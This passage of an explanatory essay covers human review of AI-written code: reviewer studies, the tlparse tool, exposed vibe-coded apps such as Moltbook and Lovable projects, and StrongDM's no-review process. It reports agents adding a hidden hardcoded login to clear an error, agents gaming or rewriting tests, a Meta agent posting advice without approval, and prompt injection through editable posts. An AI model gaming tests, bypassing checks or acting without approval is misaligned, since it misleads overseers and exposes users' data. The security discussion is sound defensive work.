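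*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell by half. From the first tenth of people's reviews to the last, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

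Yu and colleagues think habituation is the more likely explanation, meaning that reviewers got used to agents' code and inspected it less. They point out that the reviewers whose approval rates rose most also cut back most on comments. But an approval normally needs fewer comments than a request for changes, and better code would need fewer as well. The study didn't measure whether the agents' code improved, so its results can't show whether reviewers became complacent or had good reason to trust the code. Willison had the same difficulty with his own intuition.

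*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite trend in a different set of GitHub projects. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent pull requests had no human review. By early 2026 that share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for pull requests written by people. Both trends could be real if projects began reviewing more of the agents' changes while reviewers spent less effort on each one.

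But the 14% for human work is also far below the 69% that Duma and colleagues found, which shows how much these figures depend on the choice of projects and on what counts as a review. For example, in 40% of cases in Agarwal and colleagues' data, only the developer who had invoked the agent examined its change. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if the developer counts as the author.

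### What people say they read

Surveys can cover code reading that leaves no record. The highest figure for human review comes from a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it.

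But manual review doesn't necessarily mean reading every line. In the same survey, 58% said they understood the intent of a change but not every detail, and 11% said they were mostly checking that the code ran and passed its tests. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. CodeRabbit sponsored the survey and benefits if companies believe that people can't keep up, which is a reason for caution about how the survey framed the problem.

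*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a November 2026 survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, had no commercial sponsor and found similar results. In it, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code that agents produce, and 52% said they carefully reviewed most or all of that code. Half said they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. The percentages are rough, because respondents volunteered and the researchers discarded about two-thirds of the submissions as incomplete, duplicated, completed too quickly or otherwise suspect.

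In that survey, 55% of developers found large changes spread over several files hard to review, and 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 2% said that reviewing agents' code was generally not challenging. Developers also had to supervise what the agent did while it worked, such as running commands or reading secret files. Among those who reviewed most or all of the code carefully, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without looking closely. Even reading every line would not make up for this, because a command that deletes data may not show up in the changed lines.

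The October 2026 survey by Rahman and colleagues is more reassuring about how people read. The 239 practitioners said they demanded more of an AI's pull request than of a person's before approving it. For a person's change, the most common reason to stop checking, chosen by 41%, was that tests covered the risky behaviour. For an AI's change, only 24% chose that reason, and 55% wanted to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves. If they ran out of time while still unsure about part of a change, 44% said they would block an AI's change, compared with 19% for a person's.

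They also said that with AI-written changes they gave higher priority to running the code and looking at the surrounding program, and lower priority to working out the author's intention from the description. More of them ran or inspected the tests, and about one in five rewrote some of the logic to check whether their version matched, twice the share who did so for human-written changes. These are sensible responses, because an AI's explanations and its mistakes may both look plausible.

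But these answers describe what reviewers intend to do. Reasoning through every critical case takes time and knowledge of the system, and in the LeadDev survey only 18% said that reviewers regularly had enough context to judge how a change would affect the rest of the software. The same people could easily have given both sets of answers, describing in one survey how they review a change when they can and in the other what happens when they are busy.

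Practitioners' writing explains why the two might differ. Agarwal and colleagues used AI models to sort 3,100 blog posts, articles and Reddit threads about code review, then identified by hand which causes the writers linked to which effects. Many writers said that polished code makes reviewers less wary. They also said that people skim as the queue grows, and that reviewers have to reconstruct the purpose of code when no person had one in mind. Reviewers who had seen an agent's output vary between runs tended to be more suspicious and read more closely.

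Some writers feared a vicious circle in which people who skim learn less about the system and so become worse at reviewing the next change. Bacchelli and Bird's finding that understanding is the hardest part of review makes this plausible. Agarwal and colleagues present all this as claims for other researchers to test, and warn that AI may have written some of the texts. Their study shows that many programmers share Spinellis's view that AI's mistakes are well disguised, but it offers no other support for that view.

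Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that the company handles the shortage of readers by putting most of its low-risk changes into use without human review. The company counts the defects that each engineer introduces. If an engineer releases risky changes without asking for a review, a person reviews that engineer's changes until the record improves. This resembles the inspection rules for suppliers, except that the record is kept on the engineer rather than on the AI that may have written the code.

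### Values for the decision rule

The repair study gives the most usable starting point for the fault rate, at 3.7% for agents and 2.3% for people. If reading a change costs $50 and catches half of the faults, as assumed earlier, reading an agent's change would be worthwhile when a fault would cost more than about $2,700. For a person's change, the threshold would be about $4,300. This difference is small compared with the range in what faults cost, from a misaligned button to a leaked database.

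Both percentages only approximate the fault rate in the rule. Many of the repairs probably fixed minor problems, which makes the rate of serious faults look too high. But the count leaves out faults that nobody found within 30 days and those that a reviewer caught before merging.

Older studies come closer to measuring how many faults remain when a change has passed its automatic checks but nobody has read it. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two studies of AI patches for real bug reports. In one, 7.8% of the patches that passed the tests were wrong. In the other, which used GPT-4, 12.75% of the patches were wrong but still passed. Current models should do better, but passing tests is weaker evidence of correct code than it seems.

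A team also can't easily tell which changes to read. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agents' changes that later needed a repair with those that didn't, and found almost no difference that a reviewer could have seen when merging, except in the number of commits. Within a project, a change with ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a repair. Many commits may mean the agent was struggling, so changes with many commits are worth reading more closely.

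No study has measured what share of the faults in agent-written code human readers catch. The surveys record how carefully people say they read, and the GitHub studies record what they wrote down. To measure the share, researchers would have to give people agent-written changes with known faults and count how many they found, once when skimming and once when reading every line. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) ran a similar test on 90 patches, but the reviewers were Claude 5.5 models. Yee's voting experiment used human reviewers, but only four, and a person had planted the bugs.

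None of these studies has given the same tasks to current agents and newly hired programmers, then followed both sets of code changes once they were in use. Companies have the records to make this comparison, or could start keeping them. But only 22% of respondents in the LeadDev survey said their organisations track defects that reach users, so most couldn't work out a fault rate for their own agents or staff.

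## An internal tool whose code was mostly unread: tlparse

A team that doesn't know what share of faults its code reviewers catch can still ask how much a fault would matter. In February 2026 Edward Yang, the PyTorch developer who blogs as ezyang, asked this about tlparse, a program that engineers across Meta use to find out why an AI model is slow or broken. His *Vibe Coding Design Study* replies to a colleague who had noticed that AI made tlparse easy to change, but that hardly anyone could check the changes.

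### What tlparse does and who could review it

PyTorch can speed up a model by compiling it, which means translating it into faster code. The compiler records what it did in a log, and tlparse turns that log into a folder of web pages. According to PyTorch's *tlparse / TORCH_TRACE* (2025), the pages show which parts of the model the compiler compiled, where it failed and how many times it recompiled each part. Someone whose model is slow can start by examining a part that was recompiled many times.

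The program is written in Rust, and its pages use HTML and JavaScript. The colleague thought reviewers could handle the Rust changes, but the JavaScript was hard to review because few people knew it well. The colleague didn't want to merge changes that nobody could review, and wondered whether the team should stop accepting new features for the pages and tell people to vibe code their own.

ezyang doesn't say how much of tlparse nobody has read, or which lines ezyang read before giving an opinion on two pull requests. One added some records to an existing part of the report. A reviewer had approved it and ezyang agreed, because the new code was a little messy but unlikely to cause trouble elsewhere. The other restyled a view that links the compiler's output to the earlier steps it came from. It contained big JavaScript changes, "likely all vibe coded", and ezyang expected bugs. Before it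 could leave draft status, ezyang wanted evidence that people had used it and that it worked.

The one failure ezyang described came from syntax highlighting, a harmless-looking feature that colours the words in code to make it easier to read. After someone added it, very long files took a long time to process, and users found it harder to search the generated folder for a particular line. ezyang reverted the change.

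ezyang doesn't say whether an AI wrote the highlighting, and a person could easily have made the same mistake. Someone reading every line might have seen only code that coloured words correctly. To object, they would have needed to know how long real logs get and how colleagues search the folder, much as the reviewer in the invented shop needed to know about the partner codes. Trying the new version on a few of the longest logs would have exposed the slowness without any reading.

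### Signs of high and low stakes

ezyang thinks that "When is it acceptable not to review code?" is the wrong question, because review only stands in for what people care about, which is whether it matters if the code is good. ezyang lists signs that it does and signs that it doesn't. They fall roughly into four groups:

| | High stakes | Low stakes | tlparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Handles money, private data, secrets or lives | Disposable or exploratory; a starting point, not a finished product; comes with no warranty | A fault delays the repair of other systems; logs contain model code |
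| Exposure | Many people or programs use it | Only its author uses it | Very widely used at Meta, on very varied logs |
| Reversibility | Takes destructive or irreversible actions; runs automatically; other software relies on its present behaviour | Old versions are easy to bring back; no side effects or stored data | Only writes files, but updates automatically, and most users can't go back |
| Ease of checking | Does many different things; has no automatic tests, or gets its testing in live use | Output is easy to verify | Pages are easy to look at, but tests can't cover every kind of log |

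ezyang considers tlparse low stakes on the whole. It reads a log, writes some pages and changes nothing else, so a bad version can't damage the model or the log. But engineers use it to diagnose failures in training jobs, including serious incidents, and a broken version would cost them time when they have least to spare. If tlparse broke, ezyang would expect a message about it within a day.

That helps with faults that people notice. But if a bug left out half of the times the compiler recompiled part of a model, the page would look normal, and the engineer would look for the problem elsewhere. The output is easy to verify only for someone who already knows roughly what it should contain or who compares it with the log.

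ezyang doesn't count private data among the risks, though PyTorch warns users not to share the log from a sensitive model because it contains all of the model's code. A program that writes pages to the user's own disk won't necessarily leak anything. A vibe-coded page that contacts another website might.

At Meta, tlparse updates automatically, which makes a release harder to undo. In principle anyone can run an older version, but most users there don't know how. Corrected versions arrive just as quickly, which may help a team that notices a fault early. Automatic updates work less well when a fault affects only a few people, who have to wait for the next release or ask for help.

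### Making a fault matter less

Most of ezyang's advice is about changing how tlparse is released and tested. The team could keep a stable version as the default and put untested features in an experimental one. It could also let people easily go back to an older version, or run and modify tlparse on their own machines without a central release. Better tests would help, and so would having fewer features to test.

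*Redux of #78* appears to be the proposal for a "more vibe-coding friendly tlparse" that the colleague had mentioned. It takes the idea of separate versions further: individuals would build and maintain their own pages for viewing the data, copy and adapt one another's, and recommend the popular ones. A JavaScript change that nobody could review would then affect only the people who chose that page.

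The proposal has practical problems. Even a reduced log from one Meta model was 150 megabytes, and moving the bulkier material into separate files still left 22 megabytes for a viewer to handle. The viewers would also need public sample logs for testing. If outsiders could publish viewers too, someone would have to audit them, because they could send sensitive data elsewhere. And if a viewer became popular, people would eventually come to depend on it as much as they now depend on the main program. Still, the proposal is a better answer to the colleague than merging or refusing everything, since people can try a feature before everyone has to depend on it.

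### Checking by use

ezyang says that someone still has to test unread code by using the feature, and that this takes the most time in ezyang's own vibe-coded projects. *Vibe coding case study* (ezyang, 2025) describes one of these projects in detail: ScubaDuck, a simple copy of a Meta system for querying data. ezyang built it with OpenAI's Codex in three days, working during a baby's naps and using about 150 prompts. ScubaDuck only reads data, so ezyang thought the worst a bug could do was stop someone from making a query. That is slightly optimistic, because a bug could also make a query return a wrong number.

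ezyang used the program, described whatever was broken and had Codex fix it. When the filter did nothing, for example, ezyang asked for a test that would add a filter for the user "alice" and expect two rows. The test had to fail first, and only then was Codex to repair the filter. A test that fails before the repair and passes afterwards is at least sensitive to that fault.

Even so, ezyang had to examine how the tests worked. In an early version, if clicking the query button did nothing, the test could read the previous query's results as if they were new. ezyang had Codex clear the old results first.

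ezyang did read the code of one part. The first line chart looked broken, and ezyang didn't at first see a good way to test a drawing automatically. After reading the code and finding the problem, ezyang also realised that a test could check whether the plotted line was more than a straight one. Checking by use worked well for the rest partly because ezyang knew the original system from work and could tell when the copy behaved differently. Many of tlparse's users would be just as good at testing its pages, even if they couldn't read the JavaScript.

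*AI-assisted programming for spmd_types* (ezyang, 2026) describes a project that checks PyTorch programs that run across several processors for a certain kind of mistake. AI wrote all of the code, but unlike with tlparse, ezyang reads every line and feels as accountable for it as for handwritten code. Reading is still the slowest step, but ezyang could have written the program unaided, which makes it quicker to spot anything surprising and question the agent about it.

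Yet ezyang doesn't consider a bug inside a single function the main danger there, since someone can just fix it. The overall structure, the module boundaries and the interfaces that other people's programs use are harder to change later. ezyang says that judging this design doesn't really require reading every line, because most of it is already in the prompts. The main reason to read every line is so that a person still understands the program. tlparse's maintainers need to understand the parts they will have to repair, but not every menu.

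### When a bug hurts only the author

Willison approves of vibe coding personal tools because "if there's a bug it hurts only you", but he calls it grossly irresponsible in software for other people. His *I vibe coded my dream macOS presentation app* describes a program he made the night before a talk in February 2026. A bug might have spoiled his talk, but it wouldn't have delayed anyone else's work. With tlparse, though, a bug in a vibe-coded feature could break a page that another engineer needs while the person who made the feature is asleep.

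The rule depends on the author knowing who a bug could hurt, which beginners may not. Willison (2025), in *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, lists risks they should watch for. Code can expose a password, send private data off the machine, or burden other people's websites with requests. It can also run up a bill, and Willison had seen stories of people who owed thousands of dollars after connecting vibe-coded features to a paid service without a spending limit. If other people might use the program, he recommends asking someone more experienced to look at it first.

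He also recommends that beginners start in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that limits what a program can do. In Anthropic's Claude Artifacts, as he described it then, a program could load only approved libraries and couldn't contact other sites. These limits make it much harder to hurt anyone by accident, so beginners don't have to judge the danger alone, but they also rule out many useful programs.

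Willison's own vibe-coded tools, which he puts at "244 and counting", are less private than the rule suggests. He wrote in 2025 that he built most of them by accepting the result if it appeared to work, and he publishes them on his website, where strangers can use them. So "personal" has to refer to who could be hurt by a tool, not who made it or why.

### How a trivial script becomes important

Suppose a programmer asks an agent for a short script that lists the largest old files in a folder. If the list is wrong, the programmer will probably notice, and the script won't have changed any files, so there is little reason to read the code.

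Then the programmer has the script delete the files as well. A mistake in the folder's name can now destroy work, and checking the result afterwards won't bring it back. In December 2021, Kyoto University warned researchers in *【Supercomputer】Data loss in storage* (2021) that a problem with a backup program might have lost nearly 100 terabytes of files. The supplier, HPE, had installed a new version of a script over the old one while the old one was still running. According to HPE's explanation, quoted by the technology news site The Stack, the script reloaded halfway through with some of its variables undefined and deleted files from the main storage instead of a log directory. The Stack reported that four departments had permanently lost research. AI played no part in HPE's account, and reading the new script might not have helped, since the fault was caused by replacing the script while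 it was running.

Next the programmer wants to clean up a shared server, so the script needs a password, and the easiest place to put it is in the code. Anyone who can open the file can then use that password for other things, so the script can be dangerous even if it has no faults. The Stack reported that an intruder who broke into Uber's systems in 2022 claimed to have found an administrator's username and password in a script on an internal network drive and used them to reach several other systems.

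Once the script runs automatically every night, nobody looks at the list anymore. If someone later renames a folder, the script may delete the wrong files for weeks before anyone notices. A script that calls a paid service can also run up charges unnoticed.

Finally, a colleague asks for a copy. The colleague's folders have different names and contents, so the author's months of successful use are little evidence that it will work on them. *The gap between a Helpful Assistant and a Senior Engineer* (ezyang, 2026) makes the same point with a command-line calculator. An agent that added an automated test suite to such a small script would be absurdly overdoing it, but releasing the calculator to users without one would be negligent, even though the code may be identical in both cases.

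tlparse grew in this way. In Yang's *Add structured trace logs (#120289)*, a description of a change to PyTorch, it is a "POC" program, meaning a proof of concept. It later became something whose failure would bring complaints within a day. Nobody has to edit a line for a tool to reach that point, so a review triggered only by code changes won't catch the moment when the tool starts to need one. The author could instead reconsider it whenever someone else starts using it, or when it gains a schedule, a password or permission to delete.

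### What "internal" establishes

Meta uses tlparse as an internal tool, though PyTorch also offers it to the public. The label "internal" is still useful because a company knows who its employees are, can ask them what went wrong, and can usually make them install updates. Far fewer people can send input to an internal tool than to a service open to the internet, and most of them want the tool to work.

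But an internal tool can cause losses outside the company. In early 2023, Google staff used one to set up a private cloud for UniSuper, an Australian customer, and left one setting blank. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), the system defaulted to a one-year term and deleted the private cloud when the year ended. UniSuper got no warning because the system sent warnings only for deletions that customers had requested. Restoring everything took several days of round-the-clock work, helped by backups that the deletion hadn't touched. Google Cloud says the staff had followed its internal control procedures. AI-written code wasn't the cause here either, but someone reading the code could have prevented the damage by asking what happened when the setting was blank.

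Employees are also not all entitled to see the same data. In March 2026 an in-house AI agent at Meta posted advice on an internal forum without approval. An employee reportedly followed it, and sensitive company and user data became visible to unauthorised employees for nearly two hours, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471*. Meta confirmed the incident to The Information but said that "no user data was mishandled". WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* describes a separate exposure of employees' private conversations and performance data. Meta had no indication that any employee had improperly looked at that data. Neither account attributes the exposure to unread code, but an internal tool that displayed the wrong person's records would do the same kind of harm.

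Outsiders sometimes get in as well, as the Uber intruder's claim illustrates. Calling a tool "internal" therefore describes who can reach it, and only while the company's defences hold. It doesn't mean that a fault would do little harm, be easy to notice or be possible to undo.

### Reading the risky part

ezyang objects to treating review as all or nothing, and suggests spending the effort on whatever makes a project high stakes. In tlparse, that probably means the code that decides which log entries reach the page, because an omission there can mislead an engineer without looking like a fault. It also means anything that contacts another computer, since the logs contain model code. The people who use the pages can judge colours, menus and layout, provided they try them on very long logs too.

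Tests are also worth reading. ezyang calls reviewing AI-written tests "very high leverage". A few wrong lines in a test can make a large amount of unread code look sound, a risk illustrated by the ScubaDuck test that could treat old results as new.

Dividing the work like this requires someone who can tell the risky code from the rest. If the team keeps the risky code in separate files, even a reviewer who skims the pull request can see when an agent asked to restyle a table has also edited the code that fills it in. ezyang also skims for mistakes that language models tend to make, but warns that this won't work for someone who faces a lot of JavaScript and knows nothing about how web pages work. In that case, it is better to have the AI do the job with less JavaScript, or to leave the feature in an experimental version until people have used it.

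For the risky parts, ezyang prefers to be involved while the AI is writing. ezyang's *Read Less, Steer More* advises junior programmers who use agents, and who had asked how to get better at reading code, to treat the AI as a very fast typist and steer it closely. People don't complain about reading code they have just written, and directing each step gives them some of the same familiarity. If an agent works alone for an hour, its user still has to learn the code afterward, so the time saved on writing may be spent on reading.

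## When unread code meets a network: Moltbook and other exposed apps

Nearly everyone who gives tlparse a log wants the program to work. Once a program accepts requests from the internet, some of the people sending them want to break it or use it to get something that belongs to someone else. A program's exposure is who and what can send it input while it runs. When exposure grows, the program's earlier record is much weaker evidence that it can be trusted.

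An agent-written endpoint might return a customer's past orders without checking who sent the request. If the shop's own pages request only the logged-in customer's orders, every response will be correct. But a million correct responses over a year would make the endpoint no safer, because a stranger could still request someone else's orders.

The rule of three doesn't cover this case because it applies only when future inputs resemble past ones. Some visitors to a public website deliberately look for inputs that cause faults, as the "evil demon" that seemed unrealistic in a bolt factory would. Suppose one request in a million sets off a fault. At 1,000 ordinary requests a day, the fault would take nearly three years, on average, to appear. An attacker who guesses where it is can send that request immediately.

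In the decision rule, exposure mainly raises *L*, the average loss from a fault that gets through. Suppose a leak would cost $200,000. If only the author uses the program, there may be a 1% chance that the fault ever causes a leak, so *L* is $2,000. If strangers can look for the fault and the chance rises to 50%, *L* is $100,000. For an author with a 1% fault rate, reading a change was worthwhile when *L* was above $10,000, so this code is well worth reading if it's public but not if only the author uses it. That threshold assumes a reader would catch half of the faults, but a reader may catch far fewer when the fault is a missing safeguard.

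### Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a Reddit-like site meant only for AI agents, on 28 January 2026. More than 10,000 agents joined within two days, according to Fortune (2026). On 30 January Schlicht wrote on X that he "didn't write one line of code" for it and that he only had a vision for the architecture and AI did the rest, according to TechEDT's *Moltbook exposes user credentials after an AI-built platform flaw*. He didn't say in that post whether he had read any of the code, though he had publicly described the site as vibe-coded.

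The next day researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security firm, contacted him. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* describes how they had browsed the site like ordinary visitors and within minutes found a key to its database, in code that every visitor's browser downloads. Moltbook kept its data with Supabase, a database service popular among vibe coders, which lets web pages contact the database directly using a key that is meant to be public. Row-level security, a set of rules inside the database, protects the data by limiting which records each visitor may read or change. Moltbook didn't have those rules, so anyone with the public key could read or change any record.

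Anyone could read the login tokens of 1.5 million agents on Moltbook and use them to take over any account. About 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations between agents were also exposed, and some of the conversations contained keys to other services, such as OpenAI's. Visitors could also edit posts. Wiz considered this more dangerous than the leak, because thousands of agents read the posts and might follow instructions that an attacker had planted in them.

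Wiz reported the problem at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and the Moltbook team closed it in four rounds by 01:00 the next day. The team first protected the tables with agents' keys and owners' details, then the private messages. The researchers then found that they could still change posts. After the team fixed that, the researchers found more open tables, including one with over 29,000 email addresses. Wiz correctly traces the whole exposure to a single configuration setting, but the repair was more complicated because someone has to protect each table.

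Another researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the open database independently. 404 Media's *Exposed Moltbook Database Let Anyone Take Control of Any AI Agent* reports that when O'Reilly offered to help, Schlicht answered, "I'm just going to give everything to AI". Schlicht did not immediately respond to a request for comment, Carrier Management (2026) reported. Two separate discoveries within days of the launch suggest that attackers could have found the database too. Wiz deleted the data it had seen but doesn't say whether anyone else had copied any.

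Line-by-line review of the site's code could easily have missed the fault, which was a protection that nobody had switched on. A reader would have seen ordinary requests and a key that Supabase intends to be public. If the agent had kept its database setup instructions with the rest of the code, a reader who knew Supabase might have noticed the omission. But if someone had created the tables through Supabase's website, there might have been no setup instructions to review.

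An outside test was a better check. Wiz's researchers needed only one request, which asked for agents' records without logging in. If row-level security had been on, they would have received an error or an empty list. Supabase's control panel also has a Security Advisor that lists open tables (Cornelißen, 2026, *Lovable-Apps*). Schlicht could have used either check in a few minutes without reading any code, but only if he had known there was something to check.

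### The Lovable flaw

The same safeguard had failed on many sites ten months earlier. Lovable builds web apps from a user's description and often connects them to Supabase. One site built with it, Linkable, turns LinkedIn profiles into web pages. On 20 March 2025, Matt Palmer, who worked for Lovable's competitor Replit, got the email addresses of about 500 Linkable users by changing one request.

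Palmer and a colleague then wrote a script that tried the same thing on the home pages of 1,645 projects in Lovable's public showcase (Palmer, 2025, *Statement on CVE-2025-48757*). By the next day it had found inadequate rules in 170 of the projects, or 10.3%. Some exposed phone numbers, payment details or keys to paid services. The script didn't look beyond home pages, so it probably missed some vulnerable sites.

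Palmer told Lovable on 21 March, and the company confirmed receipt three days later. On 24 April it released a security scan, but Palmer says the scan only checked whether an app had any access rule, not whether the rule was right. A month later, Linkable had access rules that seemed to work for logged-in visitors, but a visitor who wasn't logged in could still read the data and add a record marked as paid without paying. Palmer published the flaw on 29 May.

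Lovable disputes that the flaw is its own. NIST's *CVE-2025-48757 Detail* (2025), the US government's public record of the flaw, includes the company's position that each customer accepts responsibility for protecting their app's data. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and still listed the dispute in April 2026. Only the customer can decide which data is private. But people choose such a service partly because they can't write or check the code themselves, so many of them will never have heard of row-level security. Palmer says the platform should start every app with safe settings. Palmer had a commercial reason to criticise Lovable, but the advice would apply equally to Replit.

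A configuration check would have found the apps with no rules, but it would have passed Linkable in May because it detects only whether rules exist, not whether they limit each visitor to what they should see. Someone has to check that by reading the rules, which are usually short, or by trying the app as a stranger and then as two different customers. Reading the rest of the code would have added little in either case.

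Fixing the platform also takes longer than fixing one site. Lovable now runs a quick scan whenever a user publishes an app and offers a deeper one on request, but it doesn't promise that either finds everything. Supabase has tightened its settings for new projects, but existing tables keep their old permissions. According to Cornelißen, the German security firm Crissy Field examined 34,545 Lovable projects connected to Supabase, collected between December 2025 and September 2026. It found that in 24,664 of them, the page sent database records to visitors who hadn't logged in, including email addresses in 7,403 cases.

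Those figures don't show what share of apps leak private data. Some data is meant to be public, such as a shop's products, and some of the addresses were public contacts or test data. The sample also doesn't represent all Lovable apps, and Crissy Field sells security checks. But the firm also found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers and over 200,000 chat messages, which were probably not meant to be public.

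When many apps share a fault, attackers can search for the fault itself, so they can find an app with few users as easily as a popular one. Palmer's script went through the showcase in about a day. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, reports that in September 2026 researchers at the security firm UpGuard could read 16,326 Supabase databases without a password, and that more than half of them held personal data.

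### Faults that a reader could see

A broader study suggests that checking the settings is not enough, despite what Moltbook and the Lovable apps might imply. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) examined 200 public web apps built almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable. AI auditors searched the source code for vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers checked each remaining candidate by hand. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the apps had at least one. Even apps of up to 5,000 lines had about two each.

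The most common kind of fault was broken access control, which lets people see or do things they shouldn't. Of those 339 faults, 338 were in the apps' code and one was in configuration. A team that checks only settings would therefore miss most of what Deng and colleagues found. However, the auditors started from published source code, so they may have missed settings changed only on a hosting company's website. The study also didn't compare the apps with similar ones written by people, so it doesn't show whether vibe coding made the apps less secure.

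Some of these faults would have been obvious to anyone who opened the file. One app's login page never checked the password, and the code contained a comment to add the check later and "just log them in" for now. A tester would also have found this by typing a wrong password. In another app, the agent had got around a login error by adding a separate login with a fixed username and password. The error disappeared and the app seemed to work, but the extra login remained. Reading the code is the better check here, because an outside tester would have to guess where that login was.

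In a third app, the agent added a check of the caller's identity to a new group of routes, the addresses at which the app accepts requests, but left 11 older routes without one. A reviewer who read every changed line would have seen a sensible security improvement but not the unprotected routes, which the pull request wouldn't have shown because they hadn't changed. Sending a request without credentials to every route would have revealed all 11, and so would reading the complete list of routes.

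Even a crude mistake may go unnoticed in ordinary use. In February 2026 Taimur Khan examined an educational app that Lovable had featured on its site, where it had more than 100,000 views. The app's login check was reversed, so it blocked people who had logged in and gave everyone else full access. The app exposed 18,697 user records, including 4,538 student accounts, according to The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days*. A careful reader of the code or a tester who stayed logged out should have caught the error.

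### "It isn't on the internet"

Outsiders can often connect to personal scripts and internal tools, even when the people who wrote them believe otherwise and so think none of this concerns them.

In October 2026 a programmer described an app with a small control server, a part of the program that waits for commands from the same computer. The server accepted commands without checking who had sent them. Other computers could not connect to it directly, but a web page could make the user's browser send it a request. Unless the browser blocked that request, the server would treat it like any other command, so any web page the user opened could stop the app. paddo (2026), in *Claude Reviewing Claude*, reports that Claude had reviewed and passed the change before a different company's model caught the fault.

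A person reading the code could have caught it too, but only by asking who else might send the command, because the lines that stop the app may have been correct. The direct test is to send the command without credentials and see whether the app stops. The harm in this case was small. If the same server had accepted a command to delete files, the user could have lost a day's work or more by opening the wrong web page.

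Apps can also be exposed on shared networks. A program can accept connections only from its own computer, or from every network the computer has joined. With the second setting, anyone on the same office or café Wi-Fi may be able to reach it. A firewall, which blocks unwanted connections, doesn't always prevent this. NIST's *CVE-2026-16503 Detail* describes a ready-made Supabase installation from the hosting site VPS.org that opened its database to every network, with "postgres" as the default password. Docker, the software that ran it, set its own network rules, which bypassed the server's standard firewall, so the database could be open even if the owner had configured that firewall correctly. An owner can check by trying to connect from another machine.

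Employees also put internal tools on the internet without meaning to. The Israeli security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify, about 5,000 of which contained sensitive company data. Some of these services made apps public by default, as Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) reports, and search engines had listed many of the apps. UpGuard's *Streamlit* describes thousands of leaks from apps made with Streamlit, which turns a few scripts into a website.

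Even a program that never connects to a network takes input from strangers if it opens their files. A customer's spreadsheet or a downloaded archive contains whatever its sender put there, including the file names. In another change that Claude had passed, paddo's additional reviewers found that a specially written file path could lead outside its intended folder, so one user could read another's files. If the program passes documents to an AI model, their text may also act as instructions.

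Stored passwords and keys make a break-in more damaging, because an intruder who controls a program can use everything the program has access to. O'Reilly also showed that outsiders could get into a person's Moltbot, a personal AI assistant, through any part of it that was connected to the public internet. They could then reach everything the owner had given it access to, including Signal messages, 404 Media reported. Similarly, the OpenAI keys in Moltbook's private messages put money at risk in accounts outside Moltbook.

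### A ladder of exposure

The table below draws on these cases and is not a published standard. It starts with the least exposed programs, and each row adds to any checks from earlier rows that apply.

| Who and what can send input | Least check before use |
|---|---|
| Only the author, using their own files and no stored passwords | Run the program and look at the result |
| Only the author, but with other people's files or with stored passwords | Limit what the program can read, change and contact; give it keys that open only what it needs; try damaged and oddly named files |
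| Anything on the author's computer, including web pages in the browser | Send every command without credentials and confirm that the program refuses it |
| Colleagues, or anyone on a shared network | Try to connect from a machine that shouldn't have access; log in as two users and try to open each other's data |
| Anyone on the internet, where the program holds nothing private | Check the configuration, run a security scan, and try to change data while logged out |
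| Anyone on the internet, where the program holds private data, accounts or payments | Have someone with security experience read all the code and database rules that control access, and have an outsider try to get past them |

The ladder covers only exposure, so a script that deletes files needs more care than the checks in its row, even if only its author runs it. Publishing a program or giving it a password moves it down the ladder, and it then needs the checks for its new row.

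In the last row, the reader should look at the access rules as a whole, not only the lines in the latest pull request. Otherwise, they could approve a change like the one that left 11 old routes open. Reading the access rules is much less work than reading the entire program.

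## Tests in place of reading: StrongDM's software factory and the Bun rewrite

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. On the ladder of exposure, code like that needs a reader with security experience. But in February 2026 StrongDM announced that people on its AI team must not review code at all. Three months later Jarred Sumner replaced most of the code of Bun, a popular program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, with a translation that Claude had written in 11 days. Both teams relied mainly on how the software behaved when they ran it. Sumner could compare the new program with the old one, while StrongDM's team had to decide for itself what the right behaviour was.

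### From a specification to a satisfaction score

*Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) describes how StrongDM's three-person team works. The team started in July 2025 with a rule against writing code by hand. McCarthy, the company's chief technology officer, had noticed in late 2024 that agents on long tasks were starting to build on correct work instead of accumulating errors.

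People begin by writing a specification, which has to set out in great detail what the program should do and within what limits. When StrongDM released Attractor, the coding agent at the centre of its factory, it published three specification documents and no code. Users were supposed to give the documents to their own agents, as Willison (2026) reports in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*.

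Agents then write the code and test it. Ordinary tests weren't enough, because the agents took shortcuts. If a test checks only that an employee with permission can open a file, a function that always returns "true" will pass, though it would also let everyone else in. And if the tests are stored with the code, an agent can rewrite a test to match whatever the code does.

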